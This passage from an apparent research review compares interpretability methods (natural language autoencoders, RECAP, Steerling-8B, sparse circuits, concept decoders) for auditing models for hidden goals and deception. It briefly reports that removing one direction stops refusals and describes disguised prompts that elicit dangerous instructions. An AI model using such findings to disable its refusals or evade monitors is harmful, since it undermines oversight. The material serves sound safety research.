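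The harder rivals were copies of the same explanation with one, two or four claims changed. One differed only in having "copyright" in place of "trademark". The original won 60% of comparisons against rivals with one changed claim, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is compatible with guessing. Its win rates were similar across all three kinds of rival, between 56% and 64%.

Some geometry explains why a small falsehood costs so little. Let E be the distance between the reconstruction and the true activation. Suppose that changing one claim moves the reconstruction by a distance d, at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, the new error is

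√(E² + d²)

If E = 10 and d = 1, the error grows from 10 to only 10.05. A move of the same size directly away from the true activation would increase it to 11.

In the tested NLA, the reconstruction missed the true activation by about 22°. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by 1.6°, in a direction 87.8° from the existing error. An angle near 90° is expected because unrelated directions in a 3,584-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Treating the angles as distances gives a new error of √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06°, an increase of 0.06°. This matches the average increase measured for rival explanations with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim the same increased the error by 1.78°, about 30 times as much. Rewording a true explanation therefore raised the error far more than making one claim false while keeping nearly the same words.

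The formula also suggests that better reconstruction would help. If E were 2°, the same 1.6° edit would increase the error by about 0.56°, roughly ten times as much as when E is 22°. But a smaller error would not expose a private code, because the false word would then reconstruct the activation best.

The 60% figure is hard to interpret because the study assumed that the NLA's original explanation was true and the edited one false. According to Lek and colleagues, however, the source text did not support 93% of the claims made by the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where a 50% win rate would not be a failure. The result does show that the reconstructor can identify an activation while being almost insensitive to the details of its description, but not how well it would do if one of the two explanations were known to be true.

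Šekrst and Geld apply their distinction between identifying and describing an activation to the parts of a single sentence. Their example is the explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second describes its role. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second part or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the score.

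### Changing what the reconstructor has to do

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing the reward. They begin with a flaw in the usual one, which is that it can give no credit for true and useful information. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) or (0,−1), and an explanation correctly narrows it down to the two horizontal options. The reconstructor has to produce a single vector of length 1. Whichever vector it picks, its average squared error over (1,0) and (−1,0) is 2, exactly what it would be without the explanation. In general, the lowest possible average error is

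2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of the activations that fit the explanation. Information that leaves the mean unchanged earns nothing.

The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1,0) and the noisy copy lies halfway between (1,0) and (0,1). Without the explanation, the best estimate is about (0.5,0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. If the explanation rules out vertical directions such as (0,1), the reconstructor can output an estimate close to (1,0), and the error nearly disappears. The verbalizer's reward is the sum of these improvements over many noise levels.

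The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support. The retrained NLAs used the standard method.

| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful for answering questions about the text and had fewer writing defects. This is an improvement, but well over half of the claims still lacked support. The method mainly kept confabulation from growing during training and did little to remove what the warm start had introduced. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours whatever helps predict the activation, whether or not the source supports it. They also relied on automated judges, and differences in how they ran the models make it harder to attribute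 the improvement to the new reward alone.

### True claims that come from the text

An explanation can be entirely true and still reveal nothing about the model beyond what the input already contains. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in two earlier methods, LatentQA and Patchscopes. They used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations.

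| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average, so a good score on these questions is no evidence that a method has found anything inside the model that isn't in the input.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LatentQA on most of the question sets. So a verbalizer could succeed by working out the input and answering from its own knowledge. When they gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked, it often answered from that knowledge. Expressiveness does harm here, because a less expressive method such as a linear probe has no stored facts to answer from.

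The same problem affects activation oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes to paraphrasing text near the activation. On all three tasks the paper tested where paraphrasing doesn't help, the oracles performed at or near chance. For example, when asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. But paraphrasing can't explain every success, because the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained sometimes named a secret word that was nowhere in the text.

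NLA explanations may also be guesses based on the input. In a test with competition maths problems, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent NLA-style explanations from the problem statement alone. The best of ten invented explanations reconstructed the activation as well as the real one did, although a single invented explanation usually did worse. The open-weight models in the test may do little hidden reasoning on such problems, but even so, good reconstruction was not evidence that the NLAs had reported any reasoning.

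The text-only comparison is easy to run and should accompany any claim that a verbalizer has discovered something. If a language model can write the same explanation from the transcript alone, an auditor doesn't need the activation. An explanation that contains something the transcript doesn't is more interesting but harder to check.

### Claims about what the model believes

Some claims about a model's processing are easy to turn into predictions, such as the claim that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 in advance. The claim "The model believes that this is a test" is harder to turn into a prediction, because no independent record of the belief exists. Šekrst and Geld point out that this undermines the usual advice to treat explanations as hypotheses and check them by other means. The advice works for ordinary behaviour, but NLAs are most needed for hidden aims and strategic deception, where researchers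 know the truth only in models they have trained to misbehave.

One proposal is for an NLA's users to report how often its checkable claims are false, and to treat that rate as a lower bound on the error rate for its claims about the model. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that the rate is a lower bound. A belief that affects the whole response might leave a clearer trace in the activation than a minor detail of the input, and then the error rate for beliefs would be lower. It could also be much higher, because the verbalizer learned to describe models' thoughts from summaries that were another model's guesses.

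Repetition is also weaker evidence for claims about beliefs than for details. Random errors seldom recur from one token to the next, so a recurring detail is more likely to be true, but a bias in the verbalizer recurs across its explanations. Before reinforcement learning, the verbalizer with the planted opinion repeatedly produced explanations calling for the destruction of Carthage, and no auditor should have concluded from them that Qwen held that view. If a verbalizer tended to describe unusual prompts as tests, "this is a test" would recur in the same way.

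To test a clause about the model's purpose, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing it, much as "rabbit" was changed to "mouse". If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score was never evidence for the clause, and the researcher should mark the clause as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies.

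Researchers could also create the internal state themselves, so that they know the right answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes steering a model towards two different personas while keeping the transcript identical. A monitor that reads only the transcript could then do no better than chance, so a verbalizer that distinguished the personas would have to be using the activations. The researchers would first have to confirm by another method that the steering had produced the intended states, and steered activations may be unlike any in the verbalizer's training data.

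## Training models so that explanations of them can be checked

Most methods so far leave the target model unchanged. If an activation doesn't hold a fact in readable form, a verbalizer can't report it reliably, and a probe can't catch a verbalizer that makes it up. A developer can avoid this problem by training the model so that there is something to check a claim against. People who can't retrain the model can instead restrict the explainer so that its answers depend on a few things a person can inspect.

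### RECAP: keeping chosen facts readable

After the audit that found so few grounded claims in NLA explanations, Dingeto tried changing the target model. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), attaches small linear classifiers called heads to one layer of the model during training. Each head has to predict a fact chosen in advance, such as where a story's character is, from the activation at that layer. The model and the heads train together to minimise

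L = L_LM(θ) + w · L_heads(h(θ), y)

where θ stands for the model's weights, L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, h is the activation, y is the list of correct answers, and w sets how much the heads count. Because h depends on θ, the second term changes the model as well as the heads. The model gets a lower loss if it keeps the chosen facts where a linear classifier can read them.

Dingeto found that two simpler approaches failed. One trained the model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions. A reconstruction leaves out details, so the model's activations lost those details too, and even newly trained probes could no longer find them. The other relied on a fixed probe while the model kept training. The model's representations shifted, and the probe's performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps. RECAP avoids this decline because its heads train along with the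 model.

RECAP worked almost perfectly on the template stories. In the earlier example, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the NLA placed her at a market with a mirror. An NLA that Dingeto trained the same way on a RECAP model correctly named Mia, the forest and the compass, and changing any of the three lowered the reconstruction score by about 0.33. Over five runs, nearly all claims about the chosen facts were true, and no private codes appeared. The loss on text rose by 0.001 nats, so the probability the model gives to the correct token typically fell by about 0.1%.

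The same explanation included predictions that Mia would juggle and find an acorn. She did juggle, but she found a bead. The activation came before either event, so both predictions were guesses. In one run, 706 of 800 such guesses were false. RECAP therefore made the chosen facts reliable without training the verbalizer to leave out details it could only guess.

### Partial success on a pretrained model

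Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, with heads that had to predict which of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. This raised the language-modeling loss by about 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 13% to 18%.

The heads can also reach a low loss when training has failed. In the first attempt with 512 words, they did so by always predicting "absent", since any one word is usually absent. A new probe showed that the training had made nothing readable. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed the problem. Dingeto always tests with new probes to catch such failures, and because the model could adapt to its own heads.

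| Result on Pythia-160M | Standard training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words named in NLA explanations that were in the text | 0.00–0.06 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Probe's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |

More than half of the verbalizer's claims were still false, even though a probe could recover the right answers from the same activations. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true statements made the verbalizer as accurate as the probe. The more useful result is therefore that the probe can check the verbalizer's claims. It caught 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. It also remained reliable when Dingeto edited explanations to contain falsehoods that would not show up in the reconstruction score.

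This protection covers only content that someone chose in advance. On the next 64 most common words, which had no heads, the probe did no better than it did on the standard model. Most of the improvement also disappeared after 250 steps of fine-tuning without the heads, though applying the heads' loss at every tenth step preserved much of it. Developers usually fine-tune a model heavily after pretraining, so they would have to keep the heads throughout.

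Even a perfect readout shows only what the activation stores, not whether the model uses it. When Dingeto patched the activations, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so the readable words may have had little effect on its predictions. The heads also need known correct answers, which are available for the words in a text but not for internal states such as suspicion.

### Steerling-8B: concepts inside the computation

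To make sure that the model uses what an explanation mentions, a developer can route its predictions through named concepts. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement is their test of whether an explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention:

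|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ and Δℓ̂ are the measured and predicted changes in a token's score, and ξ is the tolerance. Validity requires that the model's training included interventions of that kind. An ordinary language model never learns what a missing word looks like, so its response to a blank may reveal little about the word's importance. Steerling learns by filling in masked tokens, so for this model a mask does mean "no information here".

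To get agreement for concepts, the researchers placed a bottleneck just before the output layer. It splits the final activation into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 labelled concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for roughly three times as many unlabelled concepts that the model learns in training, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the parts' contributions, and the tolerance ξ is zero. For example, if the concept "sports" adds 2 points to the score of the word "goal", halving that concept in the bottleneck must lower the score by 1 point.

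This exactness covers only the last step of the computation. It doesn't explain how the earlier layers determined that "sports" was relevant, or prove that "sports" is the right name for the concept. Madsen and colleagues accept this and describe their guarantee as targeted.

It also matters how much of a prediction passes through concepts that people can read. In the base model, concepts accounted for 88% of the total size of the contributions, including unlabelled concepts, so the readable share is smaller. Removing ε would raise the figure to 100% by construction. The researchers tried this in a smaller model but kept ε because removing it reduced capability too much.

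Steering shows why validity matters. After pretraining, the researchers added concept vectors to the model's earlier layers to steer its writing towards particular topics. About a third of the concepts, typically less common ones, never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. The model had never been steered during training. Further training that included steering raised the combined score for topic and fluency from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about what the earlier version had scored when the researchers named the topic in the prompt instead.

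### What the concepts cost

Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%, so Steerling's score was about 11% lower in relative terms. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6% and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

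The concepts are only one possible cause, because the other models also had between 2 and 16 times as much training compute, and most of them predict one token at a time instead of filling in masks. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept bottleneck, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the bottleneck reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models scale.

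This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The list of concepts was the same length at every model size, so the bottleneck made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling. This put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes performance seem to improve faster with size. A much better test would compare Steerling with a model of the same size trained on the same data without concepts.

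This kind of training also requires labelled text. Guide Labs used language models to build the list of concepts, then trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. Any mistakes in those labels become part of the concepts the model learns, such as "sports".

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the earlier steps of the computation readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers in which only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. An ordinary layer connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights. At this sparsity, each neuron would have about one connection on average, which a person can follow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the connections in an ordinary network as a dense web that nobody can easily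 decipher.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes pruning sparse and dense models to find the smallest circuit that could still perform each of several simple tasks. For models with similar loss on text, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. The paper also reports that the circuits were necessary, since performance on a task collapsed when the researchers deleted its circuit and left the rest of the model intact. This makes it unlikely that another part of the network was doing the same job.

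These tests don't prove that researchers have interpreted the circuit correctly. Méloux and colleagues found that very different algorithms could fit the same tiny network. But a small circuit leaves less room for disagreement, and a reader can compare a description of it with the actual weights. Each circuit also covers a whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt, as leogao (2025) explains in a post introducing the work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had their own explanations, far more than in dense models.

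Sparser weights make a model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that it is still hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. By comparison, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, from 2019, has 124 million weights. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's post, asked how the approach could scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons and attention channels. The researchers call the project "a very ambitious bet".

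Researchers have also begun to apply sparse training to existing models. They train a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. This could let developers avoid deploying the sparse model, which is weaker. But the sparse model would then be a replacement network, so researchers would have to show that it works the same way as the original, as they do for an SAE or a transcoder.

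### An explainer that sees only sixteen concepts

Another approach leaves the target model alone. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train an explainer in two parts, an encoder that turns activations into concepts and a decoder that answers questions in English. For each token, the encoder computes

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

Here a is the target model's activation, and W_enc and b score it against 32,768 learned concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and W_emb turns the result into a vector for the decoder. The encoder has no access to the question. The decoder receives the question and this vector but not the original activation, so its answers can draw only on the selected concepts, the question and what it learned in training.

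The encoder and decoder first train together on ordinary web text. The encoder reads activations from 16 tokens, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. The decoder then trains on questions about what the target model assumes about its user, while the encoder stays fixed. The system learns its concepts without labels, and a separate tool writes descriptions of them afterwards.

The explainer eventually matched LatentQA, which reads the full activations, on questions about users. The bottleneck did more harm on some other tasks. Huang and colleagues tested whether the explainer could tell that a disguised prompt was about to get Llama-3.1-8B to give dangerous instructions. It succeeded 50% of the time when the prompt described a dream, while every other method scored below 30%. But for a more complicated disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled its success rate, because too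 little of the information in the activations got through the 16 concepts.

The concepts' interpretability levelled off at around 100 million training tokens, and SAEs that allowed 50 active concepts overtook them in interpretability. When the researchers injected a known concept into the target model, an SAE's dictionary also contained more directly relevant matches.

The main attraction is that an auditor can trace an answer back to its source. For example, Llama usually says it refuses harmful requests to keep users safe, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues found an active concept related to legal matters in 48 of 50 cases. They count this as independent support because a different process had written the concept's description.

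The support is weak, however. The description covers full stops and references to future events as well as legal contexts, so the concept might be active for many unrelated prompts. The decoder also produced its answer from the same list of concepts, so some agreement between the two is unsurprising. The list helps show where the decoder's answer came from, but not why Llama refused.

The evidence is better in a second case, where Llama sometimes says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Llama made this mistake, the decoder mentioned dates or times about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were active more than 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the mistake, a causal test that the refusal case lacks.

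The decoder can also use a concept in a way that differs from its label. When the target model assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts included ones labelled as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A person can guess the connection here, but a less obvious one could be as hard to detect as a private code.

### What each approach gives up

| Approach | What an auditor can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
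| RECAP | Whether an activation stores a chosen fact | Choosing the facts in advance and maintaining the heads |
| Steerling-8B | How much each concept adds to an output | Labelling the training data, and probably some capability |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Individual connections in a circuit | A large loss of capability at a given size |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | Which concepts an answer relied on | Information that doesn't fit through the bottleneck |

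These approaches differ as much in compute as in capability. Huang and colleagues trained their main explainer on 72 million tokens, while Steerling's pretraining used 1.2 trillion. An outside auditor with access to a model's activations could build an explainer like Huang and colleagues', but only someone able to train the model can use RECAP or Steerling's method. People who can't change the target model can also retrain SAEs as Ladner and Althoff did, which made tighter proofs possible.

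The approaches also differ in how they handle an idea nobody expected. RECAP has no output head for such an idea. In the template stories, choosing only some of the facts made the others harder to read, although this didn't happen with Pythia. Steerling can represent the idea through an unlabelled concept or the remainder ε. An auditor can then measure how much the unnamed part affects the output without knowing what it means, and so can at least tell when the named concepts are not the whole explanation. Predictive Concept Decoders learn their own concepts, so they might include the idea, but it has to be among the 16 strongest to reach the decoder.

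Weight-sparse transformers don't limit what researchers can find to a vocabulary chosen in advance. For more capable models, a developer could use an NLA to look for unexpected content, then add RECAP heads for it when training the next version. This would work for a topic or a fact about the user, because people can label examples. For a hidden goal, the developer would first need examples where they already knew the model's goal.

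## How expressiveness and verifiability trade off across the methods

A verbalizer is more expressive than RECAP and its claims are harder to verify, but the other methods don't follow this pattern. A developer who uses RECAP to keep 64 words readable gets a reliable check on those 64 words. A verbalizer can write about almost anything, but most of the details it gives have no support in the text.

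The table gives the strongest check researchers have achieved with each method. The figures for circuits come from *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which audited claims about which attention heads in seven language models carry out a task.

| Method | What it can say | Strongest check so far | Largest model checked this way | Main cost | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
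| Attributions | Which parts of an input decide an output | Proof that a set of features is sufficient | 17 million parameters | Up to 109 minutes per image | How the model combines the features |
| Concept vectors and sparse features | What a direction or neuron stands for | Causal test of neuron descriptions | 35 billion parameters | Experiments on every neuron | Weak activations, and whether another label fits as well |
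| Circuits | Which components carry out a behaviour | Interventions with a guaranteed error rate | 7.6 billion parameters | 32 to 45,000 interventions per claim | What the components compute |
| Compact proofs | How a mechanism produces the model's accuracy | Proof covering every input | Toy networks trained on one task | A handwritten proof for each type of network | Whether the leftover noise does any harm |
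| Free text (NLAs) | Almost anything about one activation | Steering with an edited explanation | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 500 tokens per activation, after costly training | Most individual sentences |
| Editing one claim at a time | Whether a claim affects the reconstruction | Reconstruction score before and after the edit | 7 billion parameters | A carefully checked edit for each claim | Whether the claim is true |
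| Models trained to be readable | Named concepts, or facts chosen in advance | Exact effect of each concept on the output | 8 billion parameters | Labelled training data, and probably some capability | How the model arrived at the concept |

Attributions convey very little information, yet the popular ones often perform near chance on questions people use them to answer, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Compact proofs describe a whole mechanism and cover every possible input, but they have only worked on toy networks.

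The comparison therefore has to include model size and the range of inputs that a claim covers. Researchers can prove claims about how a network with 17 million parameters behaves on inputs close to one image. Causal tests can be run on much larger models because they check only the inputs that researchers try.

### Confirming one circuit and ruling out the rest

The form of a claim can matter as much as the method behind it. He et al. used pairs of prompts with different correct answers. They called a set of attention heads sufficient if patching its outputs from the run on one prompt into the run on the other switched the model's answer for more than a stated share of prompts, such as 90%.

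Researchers can confirm that at most three heads are sufficient by finding one set that works. He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims of this kind, with at most a 5% chance of error on each. They had to rule out every smaller set to confirm that none was sufficient, which took about 1,000 interventions for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs.

Together, the two kinds of claim could establish the exact size of some circuits. Three models from one family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest circuit for this task had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but three in both the smaller and the larger model.

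A common shortcut is to measure each candidate claim on a batch of prompts and report any that clears the threshold. On six versions of GPT-2 Small, using 100 prompts, this shortcut accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

The certified claims are narrow and don't describe what the heads compute. He et al. also certified that in five models, removing a single direction prevents refusal on more than 90% of harmful requests. The certification took only 120 to 200 queries per model, but the result doesn't explain why the models refuse.

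### The quadrilemma

Some limits apply to every method. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that an AI system and its explanation can't meet all four of these conditions, which they call a quadrilemma:

- The system works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

Complete faithfulness is a very strong requirement here, because a fixed program must be able to calculate the probability of every possible output from the explanation, to any desired precision. The proof also covers explanations of a model's internal states, because one can treat those states as part of the output. Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang use only a necessary condition, that the explanation be short enough for a person to read.

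They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an output y from an input x, written C(y|x). This is called Kolmogorov complexity. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A completely faithful explanation gives the probability Q(y|x) of every output.
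2. With these probabilities, we can build a code that gives likely outputs short code words. The code word for y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits.
3. Anyone who has the input, the explanation and the code word can recover y. The explanation and the code word, plus a fixed decoder, therefore make up a program that produces y from x.
4. This program can't be shorter than the shortest one, so, apart from some small terms, (length of explanation) − log₂ Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x).
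5. In a complex environment, C(y|x) is large on average. A model that performs well gives the right outputs a high probability, which makes −log₂ Q(y|x) small. The explanation must therefore be long.

For example, suppose a model has memorized the phone numbers of a million people, and each number is seven random digits. We can treat a request for all of them as a single input. If the model is always right, the code word takes almost no bits. A million random seven-digit numbers take about 23 million bits, so a complete explanation must be at least about that long and, in effect, include every number.

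A model's weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, but nobody could read them all. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits per parameter. A person reading English day and night for a year would read about 4 billion bits.

It is less clear how long the theorem requires explanations of real models to be. For a single prompt, the minimum can't be much longer than the reply, because a program can contain the reply. Randomness in the environment doesn't necessarily make the explanation longer either. If many replies are equally good, even the best model gives each of them a low probability, so the code word may account for most of the complexity. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that measuring the complexity of a real environment is practically impossible.

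More importantly, the theorem covers only complete faithfulness. It sets no minimum length for an explanation that is approximately right, or exactly right about one part of the model. For example, "The model looks up each name in a table" is short, and an intervention could test it, although it contains no phone numbers. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts that matter for an application.

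*The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter post, describes a similar theorem by Shrisha Rao, which states that any explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some input. The post adds that this input may never come up in use. For example, an explanation of a model that reads retinal scans might fail only on measurements that no real eye could produce. But the inputs may change over time, and an attacker could look for the ones where the explanation fails.

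### Why expressive methods need harder tests

The quadrilemma is about how long an explanation must be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses the separate problem that several explanations may fit the evidence equally well. It describes an interpretability task by the explanations the researcher allows, the questions those explanations must answer, and a measure of error. A task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error.

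In the paper's example, a network copies its input X (0 or 1) to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation lists the units that matter and treats the others as always 0. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the input is 0 and a researcher forces one of the units to 1.

| Units in the explanation | Right output without intervention? | Prediction with A forced to 1 | Prediction with B forced to 1 |
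|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 0 |
| B | yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | yes | 1 | 1 |
| neither | no | 0 | 0 |

Three explanations fit without intervention. Preferring the smallest doesn't leave just one, because A and B are interchangeable. The real network outputs 1 under both interventions, so only the explanation with both units still fits.

Adding a question can rule out explanations that fit perfectly, but it can't add new ones. Allowing more kinds of explanation can only increase the number that fit, so a more expressive method needs more discriminating questions, which usually take more data to answer. Alignment maps of unlimited complexity are an extreme case, since they can fit any algorithm to a network. NLAs have a similar problem, because they allow any short English text but test it with only one question, whether the activation can be reconstructed from it.

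He and colleagues calculate how much data a claim needs. Let D be the average evidence that one trial gives against the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false, when researchers choose the trials as well as possible. To keep the error rate at or below α, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D

trials. For an error rate of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3. If D is 0.01, the test needs at least 300 trials. If D is 0.0001, it needs 30,000.

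Suppose researchers can set X and read the output of the two-unit network but can't intervene on its units, and they want to establish that A affects the output. A network that used only B would give identical results, so D is zero and no number of trials is enough. If they could force A to 1, D would be positive.

The same difficulty arises in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the inputs led a search to structurally different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concluded that the circuits were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that the circuit depends on reasonable choices in the analysis, but its circuits were not interchangeable. An auditor can ignore which circuit was chosen if the circuits are interchangeable, but not if they behave differently.

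*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two standard ways of removing neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their values with values from other runs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. In a related instability, swapping a few equivalent examples can change the circuit substantially. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this by adding stability guarantees.

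*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. Before the interventions on the two-unit network, this would mean reporting that either unit is enough. The claims by He and colleagues work similarly, since "some set of three heads is sufficient" remains true even if ten different sets are sufficient.

### Complexity or testability

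Some researchers think that the more complex a tool is, the less people should trust it. They accept that a complex system can earn trust. Biologists rely on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, because they can compare its predictions with measured structures. But nobody has an independent measurement of whether a deployed model is hiding a goal, so a tool's complexity may be the best available guide to how far to trust its answer. A verbalizer can also fail in ways that a linear probe can't, such as filling gaps with information from its own training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports this view with a statistical argument that when the evidence fits several explanations, the chance of settling on a false one rises with the size and complexity of the set of allowed explanations.

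The opposing view is that a claim's testability doesn't depend on the complexity of the tool that produced it. Simple tools have produced plenty of false explanations. Guided Backpropagation, for instance, produced convincing pictures from networks with random weights. Šekrst and Geld borrow a distinction from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that the origin of a hypothesis has no bearing on whether it is justified. The faulty training examples behind Claude's language-switching bug would explain it just as well if a researcher had guessed they existed.

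An invented example shows how the two views fit together. Suppose 10% of a verbalizer's claims are true, compared with 50% of a simpler tool's. A test passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and a second, independent test has the same pass rates.

| Tests passed | Chance that the verbalizer's claim is true | Chance that the simpler tool's claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
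| One | 50% | 90% |
| Two | 90% | 99% |

A claim's source matters a great deal before testing but much less after two good tests, so testability is the better standard wherever a good test exists. If no test exists, the claim stays in the first row, and the tool's complexity is a good reason for caution.

The test also has to be independent of the tool. Šekrst and Geld require a check that the verbalizer could not have adapted to during training, which rules out the reconstruction score.

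### Free text proposes, a narrower method checks

Researchers can ease this tradeoff by combining methods. A verbalizer proposes a claim, a researcher turns it into a prediction, and a narrower method tests the prediction. Researchers used this approach to search for faulty training data and to confirm Claude's early answer of 491 with attribution graphs.

The audits by He and colleagues show why an unreliable source of proposals can still lead to a reliable result. A search proposed sets of heads, and only the interventions made after a proposal counted as evidence for it, so the guarantee holds however the search arrived at the proposal. There were up to 10²⁶ possible sets, but the work required depended on how early the search proposed one that worked, not on how many sets there were. A verbalizer could in principle be used in the same way, to propose claims that an intervention can test.

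Auditors who work this way need to keep count of the proposals that fail. If an auditor tests 20 false proposals, each with a 5% chance of passing by accident, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One solution is to allow the first proposal an error rate of 2.5% and halve the rate for each one after that, so that the total stays below 5%.

Šekrst and Geld also propose that auditors use a separate field to record claims about what an activation does, and treat these claims as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. For exploratory work, they would accept untested hypotheses if the tool's error rate on checkable claims was known. In an audit, a claim would have to pass its test before it entered the record.

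The remedy works less well for the claims that make verbalizers attractive. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes truths about the input, the hidden state, and the model's whole process, such as what it intends. An auditor can use the transcript to check only claims about the input. But a verbalizer, which reads activations, can outperform someone reading the transcript only on questions the transcript doesn't settle, and its answers to those are harder to check.

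A narrower method can also test only the part of a claim that it can express. Suppose a verbalizer outputs the explanation that a model is softening bad news because it wants the user's approval. If researchers edited the activation and the news became blunter, that would support the claim that the model was softening it, but the model might do so for many other reasons. Similarly, tests of evaluation awareness can't show that what they detect is a belief.

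Finally, a check can't correct for what the verbalizer leaves out. In template texts about a marketplace, Dingeto found that probes could recover certain facts 55% to 72% of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. An explanation that doesn't mention a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. He et al. could establish that no pair of heads is sufficient because they could list every pair, up to 165,600 in one model, but nobody can establish the absence of a hidden goal this way, because nobody can list every form it might take.

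## Whether safety cases should rest only on verifiable claims

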